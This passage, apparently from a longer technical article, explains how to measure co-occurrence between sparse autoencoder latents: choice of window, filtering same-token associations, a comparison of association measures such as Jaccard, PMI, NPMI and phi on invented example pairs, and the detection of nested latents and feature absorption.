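A block's position in the context also matters. Lubana and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of activation vectors rose steadily with position, which suggests that the vectors carry more information later in a passage. Two latents that both fire mainly late in a context will share late blocks more often than their overall firing rates predict. Tabulating the first and last blocks separately reveals this effect.

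### From sentences to chapters

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* uses several windows on one text, a biology textbook, and defines the wider ones from the narrowest. The construction runs as follows:

1. Mark each latent present or absent in each sentence, by the per-latent threshold already described.
2. Mark the latent present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in at least one of its sentences.
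3. At each level, count the units in which both latents are present and compute the Jaccard index.
4. Build a graph by keeping each latent's strongest neighbours.

The threshold applies only at the sentence level. A latent counts as firing in a paragraph or document if it fires in any of its sentences, so every level uses the same firings. Any sentence where two latents both fire therefore lies in a paragraph where both fire, which makes the levels directly comparable. For any pair, you can compute the share of paragraphs where both fire that also contain a sentence where both fire. A low share means that when the two latents fire in the same paragraph, they usually do so in different sentences.

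The researchers then checked how well the graph at each level matched the textbook's divisions. The table gives a mutual-information score for agreement with chapters, scaled so that it can exceed 1, and the share of the graph's total edge weight on edges between latents that belong mainly to the same chapter.

| Window | Agreement with chapters | Edge weight within a chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.01 | 87% |
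| Paragraph | 2.19 | 81% |
| Subchapter | 1.11 | 58% |
| Chapter | 1.00 | 23% |

Counting co-firing within sentences or paragraphs recovers a book's chapters better than counting it within whole chapters. Saturation and the small number of chapters can both cause this. A book with 20 chapters gives each latent a record of only 20 zeros and ones. Any two latents that appear in the same chapter and no other have a Jaccard index of 1, whether they share a sentence or lie forty pages apart. Latents that appear in nearly every chapter also score close to 1 with each other, and those edges link latents from different parts of the book.

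Because one sentence is enough to mark a latent present, stray firings matter more as the window grows. If a latent fires by mistake on one token in ten thousand, it will be wrongly marked present in 78% of chapters of 15,000 tokens. The sentence-level threshold removes some of these errors before they reach the chapter level. A stricter lifting rule, such as requiring the latent to be present in two or three sentences per chapter, would remove more, but would also lose latents that are genuinely rare.

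The absolute scores deserve some caution because the researchers had selected latents partly for being concentrated in particular subchapters, which built in some agreement with the book's divisions. All four levels use the same latents, so that selection alone does not explain the fall in scores from paragraph to chapter. The test covers one textbook, and a corpus of short web pages might favour a different level.

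### Association that comes from a single word

The most common error with wide windows is to mistake a shared token for a shared topic. Two latents that fire on the same token also fire in the same sentence, block and document, so they appear associated in every wider window. A table of wide-window counts cannot distinguish this pair from two latents that respond to different parts of the same topic.

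Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem while looking for surprising correlations. They searched for pairs of latents with a high association score but labels that differed in meaning, so that obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet" would drop out. A language model writes these labels from passages in which the latent fires, and some are wrong. If two latents represent the same thing and one is mislabelled, the pair will easily pass this search because the wrong label makes it look surprising.

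One edge in the textbook graph joined a latent labelled "yellow" to a latent labelled "national parks". Most of the sentences in which both fired mentioned Yellowstone, but the labels alone suggest that the model connects a colour with parks. Sentences in which only one latent fired helped to expose this mistake by showing what each responds to when the other is absent.

Jiang and colleagues found that some pairs of latents shared documents mainly because they fired on the same token or on consecutive ones. They give two causes: poor labels that hide the fact that both latents track one concept, and a rarer token that triggers both latents. They call these correlations trivial and say they can be filtered out. The filter should cover consecutive tokens because one latent may respond to "New" and the other to "York". The paper gives no threshold for the share of joint firings that must be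 adjacent before a pair counts as trivial, so a researcher has to choose one.

### Comparing the two levels

The practical answer is to count at both levels and compare. You need to store the document, position and latent of each firing, and then:

1. Build the token table and the window table from the same text with the same firing threshold.
2. List the pairs that score highly in the window table.
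3. For each of these pairs, count the joint windows in which the two latents fire on the same token or on neighbouring tokens.
4. Compare that count with what chance would produce. If i fires x times and j fires y times at random positions in a window of L tokens, about 3xy / L of their firings will be at most one token apart. The 3 covers the same token, the one before and the one after.

This example uses invented counts from 1,024,000 tokens, cut into 4,000 blocks of 256. Each latent fires 800 times, twice in each of 400 blocks. Two unrelated latents would, on average, both fire on 0.6 tokens and in 40 blocks.

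| Pair | Joint tokens | Joint blocks | Jaccard by block | Joint blocks with adjacent or same-token firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | 700 | 380 | 0.90 | 378 |
| Neighbouring words | 0 | 380 | 0.90 | 376 |
| Same topic | 5 | 300 | 0.60 | 14 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |

The block table does not distinguish the first two pairs, but it ranks both above the pair that shares a topic. The token table shows the first pair but not the second. Both pairs stand out in the last column, because nearly all the blocks where the two latents fire together contain firings side by side.

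For the topic pair, chance alone would produce 3 × 2 × 2 / 256 = 0.047 close firings per joint block, or 14 over 300 blocks, which matches the count. This baseline matters more for latents that fire often. If both latents fired five times in a block, about a quarter of joint blocks would contain adjacent firings by chance, and a filter that dropped every pair above 20% would throw away true topic pairs.

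The topic pair also shows that the token table can mislead when used alone. The pair has 5 joint tokens against an expected 0.6, a lift of 8, even though the two latents fire independently of each other within a block. The excess arises because both concentrate in the same blocks. To test whether a pair is related at the token level, it is better to calculate the expected count within the joint blocks. For this pair, that count is 300 × 2 × 2 / 256, or 4.7, which is close to the observed 5, so the excess disappears.

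Two latents may fire together on a word such as "Yellowstone" and also fire separately throughout articles about parks. A filter based on the share of adjacent firings could discard such a pair. A more careful check deletes every firing of either latent that is within one token of a firing of the other, then rebuilds the block table from the remaining firings. Suppose each latent in a same-word pair keeps 100 firings, spread over 60 blocks, and we would expect 0.9 blocks to contain both by chance. If the count is 1, the shared word accounts for the original overlap, and if it is 30, the pair also shares a topic. Each pair needs its own deletions, so this check is practical for a shortlist but not for hundreds of millions of pairs.

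### Order and distance

The windows so far ignore which latent fires first. Jiang and colleagues take order into account by counting a pair when latent i fires in the user's prompt and latent j fires in the model's response. If the matrix X holds the prompts and Y the responses, each with a row per conversation and a column per latent, the joint counts are XᵀY. This matrix is not symmetric, because "mathematics in the prompt, hope in the response" is a different event from the reverse.

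In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama-3.1-8B, latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt were associated with latents for hope in the response. This happened because the answers to mathematics problems used the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase, and that multi-part problems involving a character could trigger it even in some coding questions. A prompt and its response share no token positions, so latents firing on the same token cannot produce an association here, but a response that repeats a word from the prompt still can.

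Co-firing can also be measured as a function of distance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* follows a single latent's signal at increasing distances after it fires. For a pair, one can similarly count the tokens on which i fires and j fires exactly τ tokens later, for τ from, say, −50 to 50. If the latents are unrelated and their firings are spread evenly, each count should be close to n(i) × n(j) / N, apart from small losses at the ends of documents. Latents for the same word produce a spike at τ = 0, and latents for "New" and "York" produce one at τ = 1 with nothing comparable at τ = −1. Latents that share a topic have higher counts at all distances, and the excess shrinks slowly as |τ| grows.

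## The measures and what each rewards

Choosing a firing threshold and a window gives four numbers for each pair of latents: the firing counts n(i) and n(j), the joint count n(i,j), and the number of windows N. An association measure combines these four into one score. The table defines ten such measures, where p(i) is the firing rate n(i)/N and p(i,j) is n(i,j)/N.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Symmetric | Plain reading |
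|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | n(i,j) / (n(i) + n(j) − n(i,j)) | 0 to 1 | yes | of the windows where at least one latent fires, the share where both do |
| Dice coefficient | 2 n(i,j) / (n(i) + n(j)) | 0 to 1 | yes | the joint count divided by the average of the two firing counts |
| Overlap coefficient | n(i,j) / min(n(i), n(j)) | 0 to 1 | yes | the share of the rarer latent's firings that coincide with the other's |
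| P(i given j) | n(i,j) / n(j) | 0 to 1 | no | the share of j's firings on which i also fires |
| P(j given i) | n(i,j) / n(i) | 0 to 1 | no | the share of i's firings on which j also fires |
| Simple matching | (windows with both + windows with neither) / N | 0 to 1 | yes | the share of windows on which the two latents agree |
| Lift | N × n(i,j) / (n(i) × n(j)) | 0 upwards | yes | how many times the expected count the joint count is |
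| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log₂(lift) | −∞ upwards | yes | the number of doublings above the expected count |
| Normalised PMI (NPMI) | PMI / −log₂ p(i,j) | −1 to 1 | yes | PMI as a fraction of the most it could be at that joint count |
| Phi coefficient | (p(i,j) − p(i)p(j)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)) p(j)(1 − p(j))) | −1 to 1 | yes | the correlation between two columns of zeros and ones |

Li and colleagues computed five of these (Jaccard, Dice, overlap, simple matching and phi) from a single set of counts, so comparing several measures takes almost no extra computation once the counts exist. The formulas differ mainly in whether they use N. Those that don't, such as Jaccard, Dice and overlap, measure how much of the two latents' firing coincides. Lift, PMI, NPMI and phi use N to compare the joint count with the count expected by chance. Simple matching uses N but makes no comparison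 with chance.

### Shares of firings

In a 1912 paper on alpine flora, the botanist Paul Jaccard compared the plant life of two sites by dividing the number of species they shared by the number found in at least one of them. The same formula applies to latents, with latents in place of sites and windows in place of species. It leaves out species that grow at neither site, which made sense for Jaccard because almost all plant species are absent from any two alpine meadows.

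The Dice coefficient equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so it is always at least as large as J. Each measure rises with the other, so they rank pairs in the same order and there is no reason to compute both. A cutoff chosen for one has to be converted before it is used with the other. For example, a Jaccard index of 0.33 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of about 0.5.

The remaining measures without N are closely related too. *Re-examination of interestingness measures in pattern mining* shows that a family of association measures of this kind can all be written as generalised means, which also puts them in a fixed order of size. The quantities being averaged are the two conditional probabilities. For pair C, where the broad latent fires 100,000 times and the narrow one 1,000 times, always together with the broad one, these are 1 and 0.01. The possible averages are far apart:

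| Kind of average | Measure it gives | Pair C |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two | all-confidence | 0.01 |
| Harmonic mean | Dice coefficient | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean | cosine similarity of the binary columns | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | Kulczynski measure | 0.505 |
| Larger of the two | overlap coefficient | 1.00 |

All five averages agree when two latents fire equally often, because the two conditional probabilities are then equal. When one latent fires a hundred times as often as the other, the score depends heavily on which average is used. The same paper proposes reporting an imbalance ratio with such scores, which is the difference between the two firing counts divided by the number of windows in which at least one of the latents fires. The ratio is 0.99 for pair C and 0 for the other three pairs, which indicates that only C's score is sensitive to the choice of formula.

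### Comparisons with chance

Lift is the simplest comparison with chance, and PMI is its logarithm. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied the idea to word pairs under the name "association ratio". Psychologists had measured word associations by testing a few thousand people on a few hundred words, a method Church and Hanks considered costly and unreliable. They instead estimated associations for tens of thousands of words by counting words in a large body of text.

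Unlike a raw joint count, PMI accounts for how often each item occurs on its own. Wikipedia's *Pointwise mutual information* includes two word pairs with nearly the same joint count in about 50 million words of text: "of" and "and" occur together 1,190 times, and "Puerto" and "Rico" 1,159 times. But "of" and "and" each occur more than a million times, so their lift is about 0.025, while "Puerto" and "Rico" each occur fewer than 2,000 times, so their lift is about 23,000. In bits, the PMI is −5.3 for the first pair and 14.5 for the second. Wikipedia prints −3.7 and 10.0 because it uses natural logarithms. Dividing a natural-log score by 0.693 converts it to bits, and a cutoff taken from a paper applies only to scores in the same unit.

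The maximum PMI depends on how often the latents fire, because lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two firing rates. It is 3.3 bits for two latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens, and 16.6 bits for two that each fire on one token in 100,000.

Gerlof Bouma proposed NPMI in 2009 to find word pairs that form set phrases. The formula divides PMI by −log₂ p(i,j), which is the PMI the pair would have if neither latent ever fired without the other. The result is 1 for latents that only ever fire together, 0 for independent latents and, by convention, −1 for latents that never fire together. If a narrow latent fires only alongside a broad one, NPMI equals log p(broad) / log p(narrow). For pair C that is log 0.1 / log 0.001, or one third, even though the narrow latent never fires without the broad one. Jiang and colleagues used NPMI to search for surprising correlations between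 latents within documents, and kept pairs that scored above 0.6.

The numerator of phi is the observed joint rate minus the expected joint rate, while PMI is the log of lift, the ratio of those two rates. Most of the disagreement between phi and PMI comes from this use of subtraction instead of division.

### Pairs A to D under every formula

The four invented pairs are each counted over 1,000,000 tokens. Pair A is two unrelated latents that each fire on a tenth of the tokens. Pair B is two rare latents that share half of their 100 firings. Pair C is the narrow latent inside the broad one. Pair D is two latents that fire ten times each and fire together once.

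| Measure | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint count | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 1 | A, C, B, D |
| Jaccard | 0.053 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.053 | B, A = D, C |
| Dice | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | B, A = D, C |
| Overlap | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | C, B, A = D |
| P(i given j) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | C, B, A = D |
| P(j given i) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | B, A = D, C |
| Simple matching | 0.82 | 0.99990 | 0.901 | 0.99998 | D, B, C, A |
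| Lift | 1 | 5,000 | 10 | 10,000 | D, B, C, A |
| PMI (bits) | 0 | 12.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | D, B, C, A |
| NPMI | 0 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.67 | B, D, C, A |
| Phi | 0 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.10 | B, D, C, A |

Each of the four pairs comes first under at least one formula, including A, whose latents have nothing to do with each other.

All the measures that ignore N give A and D the same score. These measures depend only on the ratios between the two firing counts and the joint count, and all three of D's counts are A's divided by 10,000. In both pairs, each latent shares a tenth of its firings with the other. For A, that is exactly the share expected by chance, because each latent fires on a tenth of all tokens. For D, the share expected by chance is one firing in 100,000.

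Pair C ranks last under Jaccard and first under the overlap coefficient. Both formulas divide the joint count of 1,000, Jaccard by the 100,000 tokens on which either latent fires and the overlap coefficient by the 1,000 on which the narrow latent fires. Jaccard is high only if the two latents fire on nearly the same tokens, while the overlap coefficient is high if at least one latent fires mostly on tokens where the other also fires.

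Pair D ranks first under PMI because its expected count is only 0.0001, so a single joint firing is 10,000 times the expected number. If one of the two latents had fired a token later, the joint count would have been zero and the PMI minus infinity, which would have put D at the bottom of the list. Pair B has much stronger evidence, with 50 joint firings, but only half of D's lift.

NPMI ranks B above D again, because it divides PMI by 14.3 bits for B, whose latents fire together on 50 tokens in a million, and by 19.9 bits for D, whose latents fire together on only one. But the correction is mild, and D's NPMI of 0.67 would still pass the cutoff of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used.

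Phi is almost equal for D and C, at 0.10 and 0.095. D's latents share a tenth of their firings, while C's fire together as often as their firing counts allow. No pair with C's counts could have a phi above 0.095.

To see the effect of firing rate alone, suppose two latents fire equally often, and the fraction of firings they share stays at a tenth as their firing rate falls from pair A's to pair D's.

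| Firing rate of each latent | Jaccard | PMI (bits) | NPMI | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (pair A) | 0.053 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.053 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.053 | 6.6 | 0.50 | 0.099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.053 | 10.0 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| 0.00001 (pair D) | 0.053 | 13.3 | 0.67 | 0.100 |

The Jaccard index stays the same throughout. PMI rises by 3.3 bits each time the latents become ten times rarer. Phi climbs from 0 to 0.091 in the first step and then barely changes, because once chance overlap is negligible, phi is the share of firings that coincide. NPMI also keeps rising with rarity, even though its range is fixed. A list sorted by PMI or NPMI will therefore have many rare latents near the top, more than a list sorted by phi.

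### Phi written in terms of lift

Phi and lift are linked by an exact identity, which takes two lines to derive. By definition, lift is p(i,j) / (p(i)p(j)), so p(i,j) can be replaced by lift × p(i)p(j) in the numerator of phi:

p(i,j) − p(i)p(j) = p(i)p(j) × (lift − 1).

Dividing by the denominator of phi leaves one factor of √(p(i)p(j)) on top:

phi = √( p(i)p(j) / ((1 − p(i))(1 − p(j))) ) × (lift − 1).

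The square root is always positive, so phi is positive exactly when lift is above 1, which is also when PMI is positive. The three measures therefore always match on whether a pair fires together more or less often than chance.

Lift and phi can give very different strengths for the same association. For rare latents, the terms 1 − p(i) and 1 − p(j) are close to 1, so the square root is roughly the geometric mean of the two firing rates, and phi is roughly that mean multiplied by the excess lift (lift minus 1). For pair B the mean is 0.0001 and the excess lift is 4,999, which gives a phi of 0.50. For pair D they are 0.00001 and 9,999, which gives 0.10. D has twice the lift of B but a fifth of the phi, because its latents fire a tenth as often.

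The same lift can correspond to very different values of phi. Two latents with a lift of 10 have a phi of 0.09 if each fires on one token in a hundred, and 0.0009 if each fires on one in ten thousand. To reach a phi of 0.5, the more frequent pair needs a lift of about 50 and the rarer pair about 5,000.

If all latents fired equally often, the choice between phi and PMI would hardly matter. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) plots the two measures against each other for an autoencoder that comes close to this. It describes each article in AG News, a collection of 127,600 short news articles, with 16 binary latents. A training penalty keeps the latents about equally common, so that each is active in 34% to 40% of articles. The multiplier in the identity then lies between about 0.5 and 0.66 for every pair, and phi is close to a fixed multiple of lift − 1. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, firing rates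 differ by a factor of thousands, and so does the multiplier.

The identity also explains why phi is a poor detector of latents that avoid each other. Lift cannot fall below 0, so phi cannot fall below minus the multiplier. Two latents that each fire on 0.31% of tokens, the average rate in Levinson's autoencoder, have a phi of −0.003 if they never fire together, which is hard to tell from zero. But a million tokens should contain about ten joint firings by chance, so finding none is evidence that the latents avoid each other. Comparing observed and expected counts directly is therefore a better way to find antipodal latents, or latents that divide a continuous concept into patches.

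Two latents can have a negative score without having opposite meanings. Iacus and Qi found a negative phi for 77 of their 120 pairs, and they point out that limiting the number of active entries can produce negative associations. If exactly 6 of 16 entries were active in every article, each active entry would leave only five places for the other fifteen, and the average pair would have a lift of 0.89 and a phi of −0.07. The effect is far smaller in a large TopK autoencoder. If 32 of 12,288 equally common latents fired at a time, the average pair would have a lift of 0.97 and a phi of about −0.0001.

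### Why simple matching is nearly always close to 1

Simple matching treats joint silence as agreement. Sparse latents are silent on almost every token, so almost every pair agrees almost everywhere. The score can be rewritten as

1 − p(i) − p(j) + 2p(i,j),

and with small firing rates there is very little to subtract from 1. Take two latents that each fire on 0.31% of tokens. If they never fire together, they score 0.9938. If they are unrelated they also score 0.9938, and if they are perfect duplicates they score 1. All possible degrees of association fit between 0.9938 and 1.

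Differences in firing rate change the simple matching score much more than co-firing does. Pair D scores 0.999982, and two latents that fired ten times each without ever coinciding would score 0.999980. Pair C scores only 0.901, even though its narrow latent never fires without the other. Ranking pairs by simple matching mostly ranks them by how rarely their latents fire.

Simple matching suits data in which a "no" is as informative as a "yes", such as answers to a questionnaire. Phi is partly similar, because it does not change if every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. Data-mining slides from the University of Helsinki (2010) illustrate this with two tables of 100 cases. In the first, X and Y occur together 60 times and are both absent 20 times. The second swaps these two numbers. In both tables, X occurs without Y 10 times and Y without X 10 times. Phi is 0.52 for both tables, while the Jaccard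 index is 0.75 for the first and 0.50 for the second. According to the slides, phi's behavior is undesirable for shopping data, because products that nobody buys would count as just as strongly associated as products that people buy together. When latents rarely fire, this objection is weaker for phi than for simple matching, because phi also corrects for firing rates.

### Windows in which neither latent fires

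Well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder, researchers studying which products people buy together found that measures of association can disagree. In their data, most baskets contain neither product in a given pair. *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis* (Tan, Kumar and Srivastava, 2004) warns that common measures can give conflicting information about the same pattern, and describes properties to check before choosing one. An earlier comparison by the same group covered 21 measures, according to *Standardizing Interestingness Measures* (2013).

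One of those properties is null-invariance, which means that adding cases in which neither item occurs leaves the score unchanged. For latents, these cases are windows in which neither latent fires. Adding them increases N and leaves n(i), n(j) and n(i,j) as they were. Jaccard, Dice, overlap and the two conditional probabilities are null-invariant because N does not appear in their formulas. Simple matching, lift, PMI, NPMI and phi are not.

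Suppose a researcher adds nine million tokens in which neither latent of pair A fires. Each latent's firing rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, as in the second row of the table of firing rates above. The lift rises from 1 to 10, PMI from 0 to 3.3 bits, NPMI from 0 to 0.33 and phi from 0 to 0.091. Lift, PMI and NPMI now equal those of pair C, even though pair A's latents fire on the same tokens as before.

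Lift and PMI depend on the mix of text in the corpus. Two latents might fire only in French text, each on a tenth of French tokens and independently of each other. In a French corpus their lift is 1. In a mixed corpus where one token in ten is French, their lift is 10. Both results are correct, because the latents are unrelated within French but associated in the mixed corpus, where both fire only on the French tokens. Which result is useful depends on whether the researcher already knows about the shared language and wants to exclude its effect. A lift or PMI score therefore needs to be reported with a description of the corpus, and scores from corpora with different mixes of text are not directly comparable.

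Null-invariance helps when comparing corpora, but it also prevents a measure from correcting for chance, because the expected count cannot be calculated without N. The Jaccard index therefore cannot separate pair A, which is pure coincidence, from pair D. This mainly affects dense latents, which overlap by chance just as latents do in saturated windows. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens have a Jaccard index of 0.33, the same as pair B's.

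### Nested latents

In pair C, P(i given j) is 1, because the broad latent i fires on all 1,000 tokens where the narrow latent j does. P(j given i) is 0.01, because i also fires on 99,000 tokens without j. Together, these two values identify j as nested inside i. The overlap coefficient is also 1, but it would be 1 for perfect duplicates too. Phi is 0.095, but two equally frequent latents that share a tenth of their firings could have the same score. Every symmetric measure gives the same score whichever latent comes first, so it cannot show on its own which latent is broad.

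If both conditional probabilities are close to 1, the latents are near-duplicates. If only P(i given j) is close to 1, j is the narrower latent. A low P(j given i) is not evidence against nesting. For example, a "fleshy fruit" latent fires on peaches, cherries and mangoes, so any one fruit accounts for only a small part of its firings.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) builds these ideas into a set of tests for autoencoders trained on images. It tests whether the child (the narrow latent) implies the parent (the broad one) by measuring the probability that the parent fires when the child does. For the other direction, it measures how often at least one of a parent's children fires when the parent does. Pooling the children avoids penalising a parent for having many of them.

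To find parents and children in the first place, they compute a version of the conditional probability that gives strong firings of the child more weight:

(sum of j's activations where i also fires) / (sum of all of j's activations).

Suppose a child fires 900 times at a strength of 10, always with its parent, and 100 times at a strength of 1 without it. The plain conditional probability of the parent given the child is 0.90. Weighting each firing by its strength raises this to 9,000 / 9,100, or 0.99, so a few weak firings without the parent no longer hide the nesting. Grandien and colleagues draw an edge where the weighted value reaches 0.9, after discarding latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images.

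A high conditional probability can also come from a parent that fires almost everywhere. P(i given j) equals lift × p(i), so a latent i that fires on 95% of tokens will also fire on about 95% of any unrelated latent's tokens, and will appear to be the parent of everything. Grandien and colleagues remove any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the autoencoder's latents, noting that these are often noisy latents that are always active. Checking the lift of each edge is a more direct remedy. Lift is 10 for pair C, where the conditional probability is 1 and the broad latent's firing rate is 0.1, but only about 1 for the latent that fires on 95% of tokens.

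Latents whose firing is nested do not always have nested meanings. Grandien and colleagues found angels among the children of a "birds" latent, probably because of the wings, in one autoencoder trained on embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions. The children of a "pool" latent included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The English word "pool" connects these, and CLIP learned from English captions.

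### When the broad latent falls silent

The conditional probabilities can reveal nesting only if the broad latent fires when the narrow one does, but sparse autoencoders often learn not to fire the broad latent in these cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

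The training penalty on the number of firing latents can keep a general latent silent on inputs where its feature is present. Suppose a model represents both "starts with S" and the word "short". An autoencoder with a latent for each would need both to fire on "short". If it instead adds the "starts with S" direction to the decoder column of the "short" latent, the general latent can stay silent on that word. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser.

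Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model whose true features they knew. They generated activations from four features with random directions. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then changed feature 1 so that it occurred only when feature 0 did. The new autoencoder's latent 0 fired when feature 0 was present without feature 1, and its latent 1 represented the two features combined.

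The toy model makes it possible to compare the scores of the features with those of the latents that are supposed to represent them:

| | True features 0 and 1 | Latents 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad one present or firing | 25% | 20% |
| Narrow one present or firing | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 0% |
| P(broad given narrow) | 1 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.20 | 0 |
| Lift | 4 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |

The features are perfectly nested, but their latents never fire together. No association measure can recover the nesting from the counts, which include no joint firings.

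Chanin and colleagues discovered the effect in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, using one of DeepMind's autoencoders with about 16,000 latents. Latent 6510 fires on words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81 as a detector of them. (F1 is the Dice coefficient between the latent's firings and the correct labels.) In a test prompt, it fires on a series of S-words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires there instead. Latent 1085's decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did.

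Partial absorption is harder to spot. If the broad latent in pair C did not fire on 400 of the narrow latent's 1,000 tokens, P(i given j) would fall from 1 to 0.6, below a cutoff of 0.9. The lift would still be 6, so the pair would look like an ordinary association between a common latent and a rare one. If the broad latent did not fire on any of the 1,000 tokens, the joint count would be 0 against an expected 99, and phi would be −0.01, which few people would notice in a list.

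A researcher can use gaps like the one between 0 and 99 to look for absorbed pairs. They can list pairs whose joint count is far below the expected count, and keep those where the rarer latent's decoder column has a positive cosine similarity with the more common one's. Latents for "peach" and "plum" could also pass this filter, since they share a direction for fruit and rarely fire together. To rule out such pairs, the researcher can read passages where only the rarer latent fires. If the more common latent's description is true of those tokens, as "starts with S" is true of "short", then that latent should have fired on them but didn't.

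Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent fires with its child, but the stronger the child's activation, the weaker the parent's. Binary counts miss this as long as the parent stays above the firing threshold. If the threshold is raised, the weakened parent can drop below it, and the pair then looks like hard absorption. Nesting scores should therefore be computed with a threshold close to the autoencoder's own, even if a higher one is useful elsewhere. To measure the soft form, Grandien and colleagues correlate the parent's activation with that of its strongest child, over the inputs on which at least one child fires.

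Some training methods aim to prevent absorption. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains a series of autoencoders of increasing size. Each one contains the smaller ones and must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. The smallest autoencoder has no "short" latent, so training encourages its "starts with S" latent to fire on "short". Grandien and colleagues tested two methods that use this nesting and found that both reduced hard absorption but still showed soft absorption.

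The way an autoencoder selects its latents can also remove all nesting from the counts. One of the six types that Grandien and colleagues trained selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. On CLIP embeddings it had the lowest reconstruction error of the six, and its graph of parents and children was empty. An ordinary TopK autoencoder trained on the same embeddings gave a graph containing about 2,100 of its 6,144 latents. An absence of nested latents is therefore weak evidence about whether the underlying model organises its concepts in a hierarchy.

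### How "feature families" use a one-way score

Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, proposed that latents form "feature families", each with a broad parent and several narrower children. A longer paper from the same team, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the procedure. The researchers had turned the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers into one vector each, and trained autoencoders on those vectors. The window is therefore a whole abstract. They then did the following:

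1. They kept only latents whose machine-written labels predicted their firings well.
2. They counted the joint firings of each pair and divided the count by the firing count of latent i, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. They dropped every score below 0.1.
4. They built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the highest-scoring edges without forming any loops.
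5. They pointed each edge from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often, and took each starting latent with everything below it as a family.
6. They removed the parents and repeated the process, three times in all, to find smaller families. Where two families had a Jaccard index above 0.6, counting the latents they had in common, they treated them as duplicates.

The score in step 2 is the conditional probability P(j given i). Each pair has two such values, depending on which latent is taken as i, but a spanning tree needs a single weight for each edge. For pair C, dividing the joint count by the broad latent's count gives 0.01, which falls below the cutoff, and dividing it by the narrow latent's count gives 1. The larger value, called the overlap coefficient, is the better one to keep when reusing the method, because using the smaller one drops the parent-child pairs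 the search is meant to find.

Firing frequency alone determines the direction of the edges. This is reasonable when the child fires only when the parent does, but arbitrary when two latents merely overlap. For example, two latents that share 15% of their firings would pass the cutoff, and whichever fired slightly more often would become the parent.

The cutoff of 0.1 also doesn't correct for how often latents fire. Pair A scores exactly 0.1 in both directions with no association, and any latent that fires in more than a tenth of abstracts would pass the cutoff with nearly every other latent. The average latent in these autoencoders fires in well under 1% of abstracts, so this affects only the densest latents, but the procedure places dense latents at the top of families.

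O'Neill and colleagues checked the families by taking the ratio of how often parents fire with their children to how often the children fire with one another. In the smallest astronomy autoencoder, the median family had a ratio of about 11, which they take as evidence of a hierarchy in which children share a parent but seldom co-occur. In the largest machine-learning autoencoder, the ratio was only 1.2. Both figures use raw joint counts, so part of any excess over 1 comes from parents firing more often than their children. If a parent fires eleven times as often as each of its children, and all of them fire independently, the ratio is 11. Dividing each joint count by the count expected under independence before taking the ratio would remove the effect of firing frequency.

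## Correcting for firing frequency

Lift, PMI, NPMI and phi all compare the joint count with the count expected by chance, which removes only part of the influence of firing frequency. Two unrelated latents score 0 on PMI, NPMI and phi, and 1 on lift, however often they fire. But the highest and lowest scores a related pair can reach still depend on the two firing rates.

| Firing rates of i and j | Lowest phi | Highest phi | Highest PMI (bits) |
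|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | −0.11 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 and 0.001 | −0.011 | 0.095 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | −0.001 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 and 0.00001 | −0.0001 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

Only two latents that each fire on exactly half of all tokens can use phi's whole range.

Firing rates also affect which measures agree with one another. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, generated 100,000 random pairs of binary columns at each of 15 combinations of rates. For each combination, they sorted the coefficients into two groups by how closely their scores correlated. The groups for rates of 0.1 and 0.1 nearly matched those for 0.1 and 0.3 (agreement of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but matched those for 0.1 and 0.9 little better than chance (0.05). The lowest rate they tested was 0.1, far above that of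 most latents, so their groupings are a poor guide to which measures agree on a sparse autoencoder.

### The ceiling of phi

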